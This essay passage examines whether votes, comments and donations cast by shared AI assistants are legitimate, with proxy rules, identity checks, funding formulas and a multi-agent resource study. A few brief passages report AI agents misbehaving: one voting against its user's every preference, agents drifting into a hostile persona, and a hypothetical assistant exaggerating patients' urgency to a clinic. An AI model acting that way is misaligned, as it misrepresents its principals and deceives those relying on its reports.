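The result of a vote is *legitimate* when people who voted against it have good reason to accept it anyway. They need a reason because the result applies to them too. If the city keeps its kerbside parking, for example, residents who wanted cycle lanes will help to pay for it.

In the version of the city where the assistant's default was A, 200,000 of A's 600,000 votes came from people whose views the assistant didn't know. Someone who voted for B could fairly ask why those votes should bind them.

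### The argument from equal judgement

The case against counting such votes goes like this:

1. A majority decision binds the minority because the count treats each person as an equal source of judgement.
2. A vote that an assistant casts by default is nobody's judgement.
3. So the more a result depends on defaults, the less reason the minority has to accept it.

The 'important question here is whether default votes could have changed the result. A won the city by 200,000 votes and would have tied without the 200,000 default votes. But if the 600,000 people who voted for themselves had favoured A by 450,000 to 150,000, A would have won by 750,000 to 250,000, and would still have won if every default vote had gone to B. The assistant would not have decided the result in that case, though B's supporters could complain that it had misrepresented some of them.

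### Why a majority decision binds people

Equal judgement is only one reason to accept a majority decision. *Democracy*, in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, distinguishes the fairness of majority rule, the value of the relationships people form by taking part, and the good results democracy may bring. These reasons lead to different conclusions about the city.

Fairness comes closest to the argument from equal judgement. By default, the assistant cast 100,000 votes for A on behalf of people who preferred B, and none for B on behalf of people who preferred A. Residents were evenly split, and a coin toss would have given each design the same chance, but the default gave B none. A defender of the result could reply that everyone had the same opportunity to instruct the assistant, but that reply is good only if people knew that saying nothing meant voting for parking.

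Someone who cares only about results has less to object to. Half the residents would get their preferred design either way, and if A also causes fewer accidents, the default did some good. But this reasoning could also justify leaving residents out altogether. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) examines an argument for replacing general parliaments with assemblies that each decide on a single subject. Slater points out that the argument, if it worked, would also support letting advanced AI make the decisions. Slater argues that it overlooks *authorisation*, because a society must authorise certain decisions to govern itself.

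If taking part is what matters, even accurate delegation is a problem. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025) argues against *epistocracy*, rule by those who know most, because it gives people too little opportunity to achieve anything morally meaningful together. This objection would hold no matter how good technology became at finding the right decision. In the city, it would apply even if the assistant had carried out all 400,000 wishes correctly. It is weaker against a resident who spent an evening explaining their views to the assistant than against one who signed up in January and forgot about it. It also counts against not voting at all.

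Giving everyone's judgement equal weight is better understood as one strong reason to accept a decision than as the only one. If it were the only one, few laws would be binding. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) argues that elected government is hard to justify on grounds of equality, because officials can rule largely as they see fit between elections. Yet most people still think they should obey laws passed by a parliament.

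People's preferences also may not add up to a single correct result. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example with seven voters and three options. Four voters rank them a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count, a wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, b wins by 9 points to 8. Even an assistant that knew all seven rankings couldn't say which option the group wanted, because that depends on how the rankings are counted.

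Revel and Pénigaud conclude that AI summaries of public opinion should inform decisions but never bind anyone. They worry that if a system were presented as showing exactly what the people want, its owners could dismiss opponents as mistaken about the people's will. This objection applies more strongly to a system used to announce the public's view than to an assistant that casts one vote under a rule everyone knows. But the city's council would make a similar mistake if it treated 600,000 votes for A as proof that 600,000 residents wanted parking.

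### Whose judgement is a default?

Many voters use little judgement of their own, and their votes still count. The bigger problem here is that something other than the residents' views sent 200,000 votes the same way. If those residents had tossed coins, they would typically have changed the margin by only a few hundred votes, but the default changed it by 200,000.

If a provider picks the default on purpose, the count includes the provider's judgement 200,000 times. This violates equality more clearly than an accidental default does, though the effect on B's supporters is the same.

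Principals may also have judged whether the assistant can be trusted with a question. Someone who tells it, "You know more about traffic than I do, so vote for whichever design is safer," has decided whom to trust and on what question. Their vote reflects their own judgement even though they never compared the designs. So the claim that a default is nobody's judgement is true only of people who didn't knowingly leave the question to the assistant.

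Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a related argument in *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He thought that well-informed citizens who didn't communicate with one another would reach good decisions, because their many small differences would balance out. Once they form factions, he wrote, the number of votes drops from one per person to "only as many as there are associations". If there were factions, he wanted as many as possible, all of similar size.

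By Rousseau's standard, the 200,000 default votes are more like one vote than 200,000, and a city would be better off with many small assistants than with one large one. Having many assistants helps less if they share the same leanings, as rival companies' models did in Japan. Rousseau's ideal also rules out nearly everything people do in politics, including joining a party.

### Parties, unions and newspapers

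Parties, unions, churches and newspapers have long led many people to vote alike, and hardly anyone thinks their followers' votes should count for less. One possible difference is that people choose these influences and can name them, but may not notice an assistant's default.

Some voters follow a party's list without reading it. In 2004, the Australian Labor Party's group voting ticket helped to elect a Family First senator. Labor supporters who used the ticket knew that their party had ranked the candidates, but many would have been dismayed by the ranking. Choosing a source seems to authorise only what a person could reasonably expect from it.

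Adding up the choices is easier to justify when residents pick an assistant because of its politics. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* suggests that researchers could build models of political parties from their speeches, votes and policy documents. A resident who asked a model of the Greens to vote for them would be acting much like a loyal party voter, and 100,000 such votes would raise no new problem. But the resident's choice covers only the politics they knew about, not a later update or a question, such as kerbside parking, on which the party has no known position.

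The hardest case is someone who didn't choose the vote but would approve of it if asked. Half of the city's default votes matched what the principals wanted, so perhaps those 100,000 should count. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that supports AI representatives, proposes testing whether people can tell an agent's decisions from their own. But Low and Duys point out in their essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation that knowing what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them. An agent that passed the test would still need a person's permission to vote for them.

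Approval after the event is also weak evidence when a person had no settled view. A resident who has never thought about parking might approve of a vote for A after reading the assistant's reasons for it, and might equally have approved of a vote for B after reading reasons for that. If they would approve of either, their approval can't show that the assistant chose correctly.

Much human influence goes unnoticed, which makes the difference between chosen and unnoticed influences less sharp. Few people can say how their parents or their town shaped their politics. But people normally cast their own votes and can still refuse to follow those influences. An assistant that votes by default, without asking, removes that chance to refuse, which seems to me to matter more for legitimacy than whether the person could name the influence.

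Parties and unions make votes more alike, but their members also argue, bargain and sometimes change what they want. They can form what the American philosopher John Dewey called a *public*, a group of people who recognise that they share a problem and act together to solve it. In 2022 ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota, came under strain when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Many of its progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and part of its rural base supported the ruling. They negotiated, stayed together, and helped to win a large package of social legislation the next year.

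The 200,000 people behind the default votes have no such relationship. They don't know that they form a bloc, so they can't argue about its position or replace its leaders. The difference is one of degree, since newspaper readers rarely meet either and some parties barely consult their members. Still, it suggests that bloc voting is less of a concern when the voters can talk to one another and to whoever leads them.

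### An imperfect delegate or no vote at all

Another objection is that the argument compares delegation with an ideal in which everyone votes thoughtfully. Many people don't vote at all, and a poor representative may be better than none. Low and Duys give the example of a tenant committee that decides on a rent increase while most tenants are absent. They want agents to represent people who have been too expensive to consult, not to replace those who already take part. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes further and proposes an AI delegate for every citizen, which would read every bill and vote according to that citizen's preferences.

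Suppose a million residents are eligible to vote, and half prefer design A and half design B. A's supporters are keener, so 36% of them vote, compared with 24% of B's. Turnout is then 30%, and A wins by 60% to 40%. Now suppose assistants vote on behalf of the 700,000 residents who stayed at home, matching the resident's preference 85% of the time.

| Who votes | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share |
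|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, for themselves | 500,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| 30% of residents | 180,000 | 120,000 | 60% |
| Everyone else through assistants, 15% of each side wrong | 509,000 | 491,000 | 50.9% |
| Everyone else through assistants, all errors towards A | 605,000 | 395,000 | 60.5% |

If the errors fall equally on both sides, delegation is much fairer than leaving those votes uncast. If they all favour A, the total is slightly further from what residents want than it was at 30% turnout. Even then, 595,000 people who would not have voted benefit from having a vote cast as they wished. But the result also looks more authoritative than it is. With 30% turnout, it is obvious that most people didn't vote, whereas the delegated vote would seem to show that 605,000 residents favour parking.

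Giving everyone a delegate also overrides people who abstain on purpose. Some have no view, some dislike both designs, and some think it fairer to leave the choice to the people who use the streets. In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, Frazier imagines a state that offers each voter an AI clone built from their social media, tax returns and streaming accounts. Turnout reaches nearly 90%, with clones casting about a third of the votes, and a losing candidate sues. The state replies that proxy voting was fairly common in colonial America. The clones' developers say that using one is more like searching the web for advice than giving away your vote. Frazier sides with the candidate. He reads the US Constitution as forbidding officials to count any vote that a human did not explicitly cast, and he fears that AI votes would make elections less legitimate even as turnout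 rose.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are more hopeful in their AI Frontiers essay on personal political proxies. They argue that proxies could also help people whom elections represent badly, such as a minority that loses in every district, and even suggest AI representatives for children, animals and future generations. None of these groups could authorise or correct a proxy, so the case for giving them one has to rest on their interests, not their consent.

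### What a representative owes people

In his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke told the voters who had just sent him to Parliament that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". He would listen to their opinions but would not take orders. The speech is the classic defence of acting as a trustee instead of a delegate.

Burke's reasons don't transfer easily to an assistant. He objected to binding instructions partly because they settle a question before it is debated, and the people who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. An assistant that votes by default has no instructions to follow, but it hasn't taken part in a debate. Bristol's voters could also hold Burke to account, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election there when it became clear that he would lose.

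According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four ideas of representation that people often confuse. *Formalistic* representation concerns how representatives get their authority and how they answer for using it. *Descriptive* representation means resembling the people represented, *symbolic* means standing for them in their eyes, and *substantive* means acting in their interests.

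The city's assistant meets some of these standards better than others. It has authority if its users knowingly authorised it, but it is not accountable unless they can see its votes and dismiss it. Its total of 300,000 to 100,000 doesn't resemble the even split among its users. Many users who have forgotten about it may not accept it as their representative. Whether it serves their interests depends on facts about streets that the count can't settle. A provider that defends its assistant by pointing only to users' consent has therefore answered only one part of the question.

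Pitkin thought that theorists should not try to reconcile the competing demands on delegates and trustees. In practice, a principal could ask an agent to be partly a delegate and partly a trustee, by giving it room for judgement within set limits. For example, one student in the Stanford class described in *Training AI to Govern for Us* gave his agent only five answers, but each included a rule, the evidence the agent should use, and the cases where the rule shouldn't apply.

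The teachers also put the students' agents in a simulated legislature where the agents had discretion over their votes and could trade them for tokens, and nobody could intervene. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the others. The student said this was the part that best matched what he wanted. Another student watched her agent vote against every one of her preferences without giving a clear reason.

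### The habit of deciding for oneself

Even a faithful assistant might leave its users less able to make political decisions. Schneier and Sanders call this the most basic worry about proxies. They add that someone who starts to believe the AI's account of their preferences could lose any convictions of their own. In the city, a resident who favours parking might change their mind after talking to a neighbour whose child cycles to school, but the two residents' assistants would vote without that conversation.

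Low and colleagues recognise this problem in HABERMOLT, their site where agents debate for their users. Supporters of deliberation value it partly because it changes people's minds, but HABERMOLT's users are absent from most of the deliberation. They might still change their views after reading the winning statement, but the researchers could not tell whether this happened.

There is little direct evidence that delegation weakens civic skills, and many people get little practice in them now. An assistant that asks good questions could give them more. One student in the Stanford class asked his agent what it had assumed about him. It replied that he wanted to make companies more transparent, not restrict them. This was right, but he had never put it that way himself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports that researchers and tool builders at a workshop in Seoul in July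 2026 suggested that AI may help citizens' assemblies more by improving members' discussions than by adding participants. An assistant's effect on the habit of deciding probably depends on whether it prepares people to choose or chooses for them.

### Conditions that supporters and critics share

People who disagree about whether assistants should ever vote agree on much of what a legitimate delegate would need.

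Adding up one assistant's choices would need real authorisation from the people it acts for. They would have to know which decisions they have handed over and what the assistant will do if it doesn't know their view. Low and Duys want agents to recognise when they are guessing, and the Collective Intelligence Project wants them to return unclear or important decisions to the person. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, already works in a similar way. Its AI interviews citizens about problems and summarises what they say, but the party receives a summary only if the citizen confirms it.

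People would also need to be able to correct the assistant and withdraw from the arrangement. HABERMOLT shows that providing a way to make corrections is not enough. A weekly email pointed users to the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion. Those revisions could guide the agent in future but didn't repair similar mistakes in earlier debates. In a vote, a correction would have to arrive before the count.

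Adding up the choices would also be legitimate only if no one could secretly steer the assistant, a condition that Schneier and Sanders also set. Andrew Hall makes an enthusiastic case for AI delegates in *Building Political Superintelligence*, but he asks what an agent would do if its user told it to file a complaint against the company that built its model. He wants agents to have something close to a *fiduciary* duty, the legal duty of a lawyer or trustee to put a client's interests first, with technical checks that would reveal a breach. He also warns that agents can drift even when no one interferes with them. In his experiments, agents given repetitive work were more likely to adopt the persona of an aggrieved Marxist.

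Hall would start with shareholder votes, online organisations and school board meetings, where failures do less harm. Frazier wants a human to cast every public vote, even if all these conditions are met. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) also opposes any role for language models in formal democratic decisions, because people with conflicting interests need fair and transparent procedures. It proposes using them instead to help citizens find information, form groups and hold leaders to account. A resident could accept that kind of help with the street designs and still cast their own vote.

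## How can those who count votes, comments and gifts allow for shared assistants?

A council, an election office or a fund that matches donations can rarely inspect the assistants people use, but it decides who may take part and how to count what they submit. When people delegate their choices to an assistant, those choices may match because the people themselves agree, because the assistant has a shared default, or because someone has changed the model for everybody. Many existing safeguards are designed only to keep out invented people, so an agency could verify every name on its list and still have a misleading total.

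### One real person behind each act

The simplest checks ask people to solve a puzzle that only humans are supposed to be able to solve, or to give a detail such as their ZIP code. The South Coast air district, which received the 20,000 emails about gas heaters, is considering human verification for every comment, Planning Magazine reports. Kelly Hickler, the planner who works on public engagement, prefers small checks such as ZIP codes, because people who worry about data leaks may otherwise stay silent. But a campaign can easily look up ZIP codes, and puzzles no longer work well. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) cites a program that passes every challenge of one common type in no more attempts than a person needs.

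A *personhood credential* is a stronger check. An issuer, such as a tax office, confirms that someone is a real person who hasn't already had a credential from it. That person's phone can then prove to a petition site that it holds a valid credential, without revealing a name. The site sees a pseudonym that works only there, so it can refuse a second signature from the same holder but can't track them elsewhere, even with the issuer's help. *Personhood credentials* (2024) recommends several issuers, so that none has too much power over people's access. Somebody could then collect one credential from each. That is tolerable on a discussion site, but a vote would have to accept credentials from only one issuer.

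Porcelli's design would use the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer their residents. The wallet shows official identity data to one issuer, which signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them, and the browser uses up a token at each site it visits. The limit isn't reliable yet, because current wallet specifications let one person hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer. Comments and votes would also need a lasting pseudonym for each site, which the wallets don't support. The design excludes anyone who lacks official identity data or a device to store it on.

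Private companies offer similar proofs. World, which scans people's irises, says it has verified about 18 million people. In October 2026 it launched tools for banks that can also verify AI agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

A credential proves that a person exists, but the person may have rented it out. Idena, an online network, verified its members with tests that everyone took at the same time. Porcelli cites research showing that organisers then paid members for access to their accounts, and that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Renting accounts from real people still costs more than inventing people, so credentials should reduce fraud even if they can't end it.

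These checks do nothing about a shared default. Porcelli's tokens are designed to count a program that someone has sent as that person, and they carry no information about what the program writes. *Personhood credentials* also acknowledges that a holder could hand a verified account to an AI. In the city with two street designs, all 400,000 principals are real and would pass any of these checks, but the default would still produce 200,000 votes for A.

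### Signed permission

A credential also doesn't show that its holder agreed to a particular act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed record that would let a website confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The record would build on the system people already use to let an app read their calendar. A resident could permit an agent to comment on street plans until June and do nothing else, and the council's website would reject the agent's comment on schools.

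Payment companies are already building something similar. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes two protocols for purchases by agents. Google's ties the customer's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction, and Visa's lets a shop check that an agent is genuine. A council could likewise require residents to sign the exact text of a comment, which would show that they approved the text but not that they read it.

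The weak point is translating what someone wants into the permissions on record. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received, but that choosing the initial permissions may depend on a model. If a resident says "deal with the council for me", the model's default may determine what the agent is permitted to do.

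Signed records could still help with defaults and central changes if they named the model and its version as well as the app. The council could then report that 310,000 of 400,000 comments came through one company's model, or notice that comments changed sides on the day of an update. This would reduce privacy somewhat. Porcelli's tokens hide whether a program is acting, whereas South and colleagues want this disclosed to the website. A compromise might be to label a comment with the model's name but not the resident's.

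### Fees and rate limits

Governments can also make each submission harder or more expensive. They did so in 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Such measures are quick to introduce, and they worked in earlier surges.

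Fees, in-person appointments and closed websites reduce volume whatever its cause, and Schmitz and colleagues warn that they mostly deter people who are poorer or less confident online. A $5 fee on 20,000 letters comes to $100,000, which an industry group might willingly pay on behalf of its supporters, while a resident with little money might not spend $5 on a comment. Blocking an internet address can also shut out everyone else who shares it, such as the users of a public library. In many places, the law forbids charging people to apply for welfare.

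A limit on submissions per person is fairer. It would have stopped the person who sent 457 comments on Japan's energy plan, but it only works with one of the identity checks above. It also makes no difference when 400,000 people each send one comment through the same assistant. And it doesn't make comments shorter, so an agency that receives twenty pages about a blocked driveway would also need a length limit.

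### How many people may one proxy represent?

Electoral law has long limited how many votes one person can cast for others. A British voter may act as proxy for at most four people. No more than two of them may be ordinary voters living in the country, and the others must be registered as overseas voters or service voters, such as soldiers. A French voter may hold at most two proxies, only one of them from within France. Some organisations have similar rules. In a German cooperative, one proxy may represent at most two members.

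These limits work because human proxies are separate people, and one can be bribed or mistaken without the others. If the British limit of two applied to each copy of an assistant, the provider could run 200,000 copies, all with the same default, and represent all 400,000 principals. A limit on assistants would have to apply to the underlying model, or to the company that controls it.

Those who count votes could limit how many one model casts, as French law limits proxies in apartment buildings. An owner's proxy may normally hold no more than three other owners' votes, but may hold more if the total, including any of the proxy's own, stays within 10% of the building's votes. A 10% limit on each model would let the city's assistant vote for 100,000 people instead of 400,000. Suppose that, as before, those people are evenly split and half of them have told the assistant nothing, and that everyone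 else votes for themselves and splits evenly. The default then gives A a lead of 50,000 votes instead of 200,000, still enough to decide an otherwise tied contest. If four companies' models each voted for 100,000 people and had the same default, the lead would be 200,000 again.

The other 300,000 people would have to vote for themselves or choose another assistant. Those who had given their assistant careful instructions could fairly object, since no law stops 40% of voters from following the same party. Limiting only votes cast without instructions would avoid this objection and deal more directly with the default.

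British company law treats proxies differently depending on how the meeting votes. On a show of hands, a proxy for many shareholders normally has one vote, or one for and one against if the shareholders' instructions conflict. In a formal poll, the proxy casts all of those shareholders' votes. A show of hands quickly settles matters that few people dispute, and a poll is available when the numbers matter. An organisation could do the same with assistants by counting each model once in an informal consultation and counting every person it represents in a binding vote.

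### Votes without instructions

With *proportional voting*, a proxy needs no default for people who give no instructions. If 60% of those who gave instructions chose A, the proxy casts 60% of the remaining votes for A too. Some American stockbrokers do this on routine matters with the shares of clients who send no instructions.

In the city, 200,000 principals told the assistant enough for it to vote as they would, and they were evenly split. Proportional voting would so divide the other 200,000 votes evenly too, producing a tie at 500,000 each. Many of those other 200,000 votes would still be wrong, but the errors would cancel in the total.

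The method depends on the silent people having the same views as those who gave instructions. Suppose cyclists are keener to explain themselves, so that 60% of the instructed principals prefer B and 60% of the silent ones prefer A, while the city as a whole is still evenly split.

| What the assistant does for silent principals | A's share if they are evenly split | A's share if 60% of them prefer A |
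|---|---|---|
| Votes for A by default | 60% | 58% |
| Abstains | 50% | 47.5% |
| Votes in proportion to the instructed principals | 50% | 46% |

In the last column, proportional voting does slightly worse than abstaining because it gives the cyclists' opinions extra weight. But if the silent principals had been like the others, with 60% of them preferring B, A's true share would have been 46%, and proportional voting would have been exactly right. The tally is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the votes which method is better. Abstaining has the advantage of not claiming to speak for people who may have stayed silent on purpose. Proportional voting also magnifies a central change, because if someone tampers with the instructed votes, the votes cast for silent principals change too.

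Both methods require the assistant to mark which votes people gave it instructions for, and the provider would have to mark them honestly. Some electoral laws require an automatic recount after a close result, and an organisation with this information could adopt a similar rule. If the winning margin is no larger than the number of people whose votes were cast by default, it would ask those people again before announcing a winner. In the city, the margin and the number of default votes are both 200,000, so the organisation would have to ask.

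### Weighing reasons instead of counting letters

An official who only needs to know what the arguments are can give much less weight to the number of letters. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures, set out how to do this in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). It distinguished mass comments, which real people send in large numbers, from comments generated by software and comments sent under someone else's name.

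For mass comments, ACUS recommended a shared tool that groups identical or nearly identical texts. Agencies could also invite organisers to submit one comment with many signatures, and could publish one copy of each repeated letter. Any total they report should still include every copy, preferably with the number of copies stated separately. Agencies should flag comments they know to be computer-generated, where feasible, and let people remove their names from comments they never sent. A correct total also requires a counter that nobody can inflate. Marcum and Haddad found that regulations.gov lacked one until September 2026.

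ACUS took no position on how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments, a question its critics thought important. The campaign group Free Press worried that an earlier draft could still "denigrate" genuine mass comments as a disruption. The Center for Progressive Reform accepts that rulemaking isn't a referendum, but points out that the law invites people to submit "data, views, or arguments". A view can matter even when it contains no new fact. For example, if a rule depends partly on how much people dislike noise, their dislike is part of the evidence.

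The 2021 categories do not fit delegation well. When the owner of a dry-cleaning shop gives an assistant facts about solvents and the assistant writes the letter, the substance still comes from the owner. An agency that set the letter aside as computer-generated could overlook those facts.

Since a search for matching text misses reworded letters, agencies can group comments by argument instead. Suppose 10,000 letters about the street designs contain six arguments. Officials could answer all six and note how many letters contain each one. An argument that the assistant added to 5,000 letters by default would then need only one answer. But grouping can't recover arguments the assistant left out. If the assistant always mentions traffic speed and never asks about deliveries, the council may not hear about the vans that block the road every morning.

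The AI tools that sort comments can make the same kind of mistake. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found, including one to analyse opinions in British planning consultations. If the model that sorts the letters overlooks the same things as the model that wrote them, people may not notice what is missing. Staff could check by reading 200 randomly chosen letters. If none of them contains a point missing from the summary, probably no more than about 1.5% of all the letters do, which could still be 150 letters out of 10,000.

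ACUS returned to the subject in October 2026, when it asked the public how agencies should process comments, with replies due by 28 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Adopt Tips to Make Bureaucracy Slightly Less Clunky* (2026). The project covers how agencies buy and use AI to receive, analyse and answer comments. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) reports that the full conference would consider recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will be without new ones for at least a year.

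### Asking a random sample

Officials who want to know what the public thinks can survey a random sample of residents. A sample of 1,000 gives the city's split to within about 3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, if everyone answers. A million comments can't do this, because the people who comment choose themselves. Sampling also avoids the effect of an assistant's default, provided that residents answer the questions themselves. Officials can be more confident of this with phone or in-person interviews than with online surveys, which someone could ask an assistant to fill in.

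Surveys take time and money, and people who refuse to answer may differ from those who answer. But Marcum and Paine find that few federal proposals attract very large, organised responses, so an agency could save its surveys for those. A citizens' assembly, in which a random group of residents studies a question together, costs more per person and is usually too small to measure opinion precisely, with a margin of error of about 10 points for 100 members. Its strength is that members hear evidence and each other's reasons before they decide.

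A sample can also test whether an assistant represented its principals. Suppose the city picks 400 of them at random and asks which design they prefer. About 200 would say A, but the assistant would have cast about 300 of their votes for A. The margin of error is about 5 points, so a 25-point gap would be obvious. The city would also find that nearly all the errors favoured A, which would distinguish a shared default or a central change from real agreement and ordinary inaccuracy.

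A small tilt is much harder to find. Suppose the assistant makes ordinary errors for 15% of its users, equally in both directions, and someone has also switched 1 vote in 100 from B to A. The city would have to interview about 6,000 users to have a 50% chance of noticing. It would also need most of them to reply, but the South Coast district heard back from very few of the people it contacted. And people who have never thought about parking may make up an answer on the spot.

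### Discounting similar supporters

Some funds that match donations deliberately pay more when many people support the same project, which makes them especially sensitive to shared assistants. Under *quadratic funding*, a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl developed, a project with gifts of c₁, c₂ and so on receives:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and the fund adds nothing. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, so the project gets 100 squared, or $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. In practice the fund has a fixed budget and scales its payments down. The idea is that a project with many supporters probably benefits many people, each of whom would otherwise be tempted to leave the cost to the others.

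A single assistant that picked the same charity for 100 donors would trigger the full $9,900, even if none of them had heard of the charity. In *Beyond Collusion Resistance* (2022), Joel Miller, Glen Weyl and Leon Erichsen propose accounting for connections between donors. In the simplest version, the fund sorts donors into groups, adds up the gifts within each group, and only then takes the square roots.

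| How the fund groups 100 donors of $1 | Sum of the square roots | Project receives | Fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 groups of one | 100 × √1 = 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| Four groups of 25 | 4 × √25 = 20 | $400 | $300 |
| One group of 100 | √100 = 10 | $100 | $0 |

Their fuller versions let a donor belong to several groups and reduce the payment further when members of different groups have ties to each other.

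Buterin had suggested another method in 2019, which compares donors two at a time and needs no groups. The ordinary formula pays a bonus for every pair of donors to a project. For two gifts of $1 the bonus is $2, and 100 donors form 4,950 pairs, which gives the same $9,900. Buterin multiplies each pair's bonus by:

M / (M + k)

Here M is an amount the fund chooses, and k measures how much the two donors' gifts overlap across all projects. For each project they both support, k increases by the square root of the product of their gifts. If M is $1 and two donors each give $1 to the only project they share, the fund pays half of their bonus. If their assistant gives $1 from each of them to the same ten projects, k is 10 and the fund pays one eleventh of their bonus on each project. With 100 such donors, the fund's payment to each project falls from $9,900 to $900.

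Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software, has run quadratic funding rounds since 2019 and has used both pairwise and cluster discounts. It also checks donors' identities, because splitting one gift among many fake accounts increases the payment. Gitcoin has shown that a fund can use such discounts, but not that the discounts can identify donors who share an assistant.

The main objection is that the discounts penalise real communities. The parents who support a local youth club probably know each other, live nearby and give to the same school, so a fund might treat them as one group and add little to their gifts. Yet they have a good reason to agree, since the club looks after their children. A similarity discount can't distinguish these parents from donors who accepted a default, or from people whose assistant faithfully carried out the same wish for each of them. Whoever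 defines the groups gains power over the money, much as whoever draws electoral boundaries gains power over seats. The calculation also needs records of who gave to what, which some donors would rather keep private.

This seems tolerable in a matching fund, because donors' own gifts still arrive in full and nobody has a right to the extra money. A vote is different, because the principle of one person, one vote entitles each voter to equal weight. If the city treated its 400,000 delegated votes as one group and took the square root, they would count as about 632 votes. That would make the default almost harmless, but it would also remove nearly all the voting weight of the 200,000 people who had told the assistant what they wanted.

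## What should the assistant and its provider do?

Officials who count delegated votes can seldom tell whether a vote follows a person's instructions or an assistant's default. The provider can, so it is better placed to prevent defaults from distorting the total. But it has also promised to serve its users, and a choice that makes sense for each user can still have that effect.

Suppose the assistant in the city knows nothing about one resident's views except that 60% of people like her prefer design A. If results normally swing by 3 points, as before, voting for A instead of abstaining raises the chance that her preferred design wins by about 1 in 750,000. An assistant that considered only her would vote for A, even for such a small benefit. But the provider makes the same guess for 200,000 people. If they had voted for themselves, they would have given A a lead of 40,000 votes, whereas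 the guess gives it a lead of 200,000.

### Loyalty and the combined effect

An assistant that serves each user alone has one aim, and the user can judge how well it meets that aim. Lawyers are likewise expected to argue each case as well as they can, even when the court has many similar cases. If the assistant also weighs the combined effect of its work for all users, someone, probably the provider, has to decide what a good combined effect is. Users also couldn't easily tell when their assistant had held back for the sake of others, and they might lose out to people whose assistants never hold back.

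On the other side, the provider may be able to change one rule and prevent a harm that no single user causes or can prevent. Sometimes the users themselves benefit. In the earlier example of two routes to work, every driver did better when the assistant tossed a coin for each of them than when it ignored the combined effect of its advice.

Scarce appointments are harder, because the users compete. Suppose 100 people use the same assistant to ask a clinic for one of 20 same-day appointments, and 20 of them urgently need one. If the assistant describes everyone's condition accurately, the clinic can see all 20. If it calls every case urgent, the clinic has to choose at random and on average sees only 4 of them. If the assistant already exaggerates for 79 of the 80 less urgent patients, exaggerating for the last one lowers that average only from 4.04 to 4.00. Being honest for that one person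 would therefore barely help the urgent patients, and that person would lose a chance of an appointment. Being honest for all 100 would solve the problem, and the assistant wouldn't have to weigh one patient against another, because the clinic would do that.

In a contested vote, the provider might notice that all its assistant's guesses favour A. It could switch some of them to B to balance them, or back whichever design it believes is safer, but either would take the decision away from the voters. It could instead stop guessing. Each person without a recorded view would then lose about 1 chance in 750,000, and people who gave instructions would lose nothing.

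So loyalty to each principal and concern for the combined effect of acting for many people conflict less than they seem to. An assistant can follow its principal's actual wishes, honestly and within the rules, whatever the combined effect. The provider can consider that effect when it decides what the assistant does for principals who have no wishes on the matter, since loyalty gives little guidance there.

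### When separate agents share something scarce

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well separate agents share limited resources when their users want different things. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. Researchers shared a budget for AI computing, programmers tried to get changes into a project before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip. In each setting, Paliskara and colleagues compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that acted for everyone.

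The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's models, when the separate agents could send each other messages. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the maximum possible. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents after the best fix |
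|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Programming deadline | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Being able to send messages didn't always help. Opus 5 agents that couldn't send them achieved only 7% on the computing budget, but at the clinic they did better without messages, probably because they could all read the same calendar and patient notes.

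The teams failed mainly for reasons other than excessive loyalty to their own users. In the computing budget task, many agents never acted, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 agents to 16. When Opus 5 agents at the clinic missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had usually pressed that patient's case too weakly, booking a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the group orders, a message about the special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message arrived.

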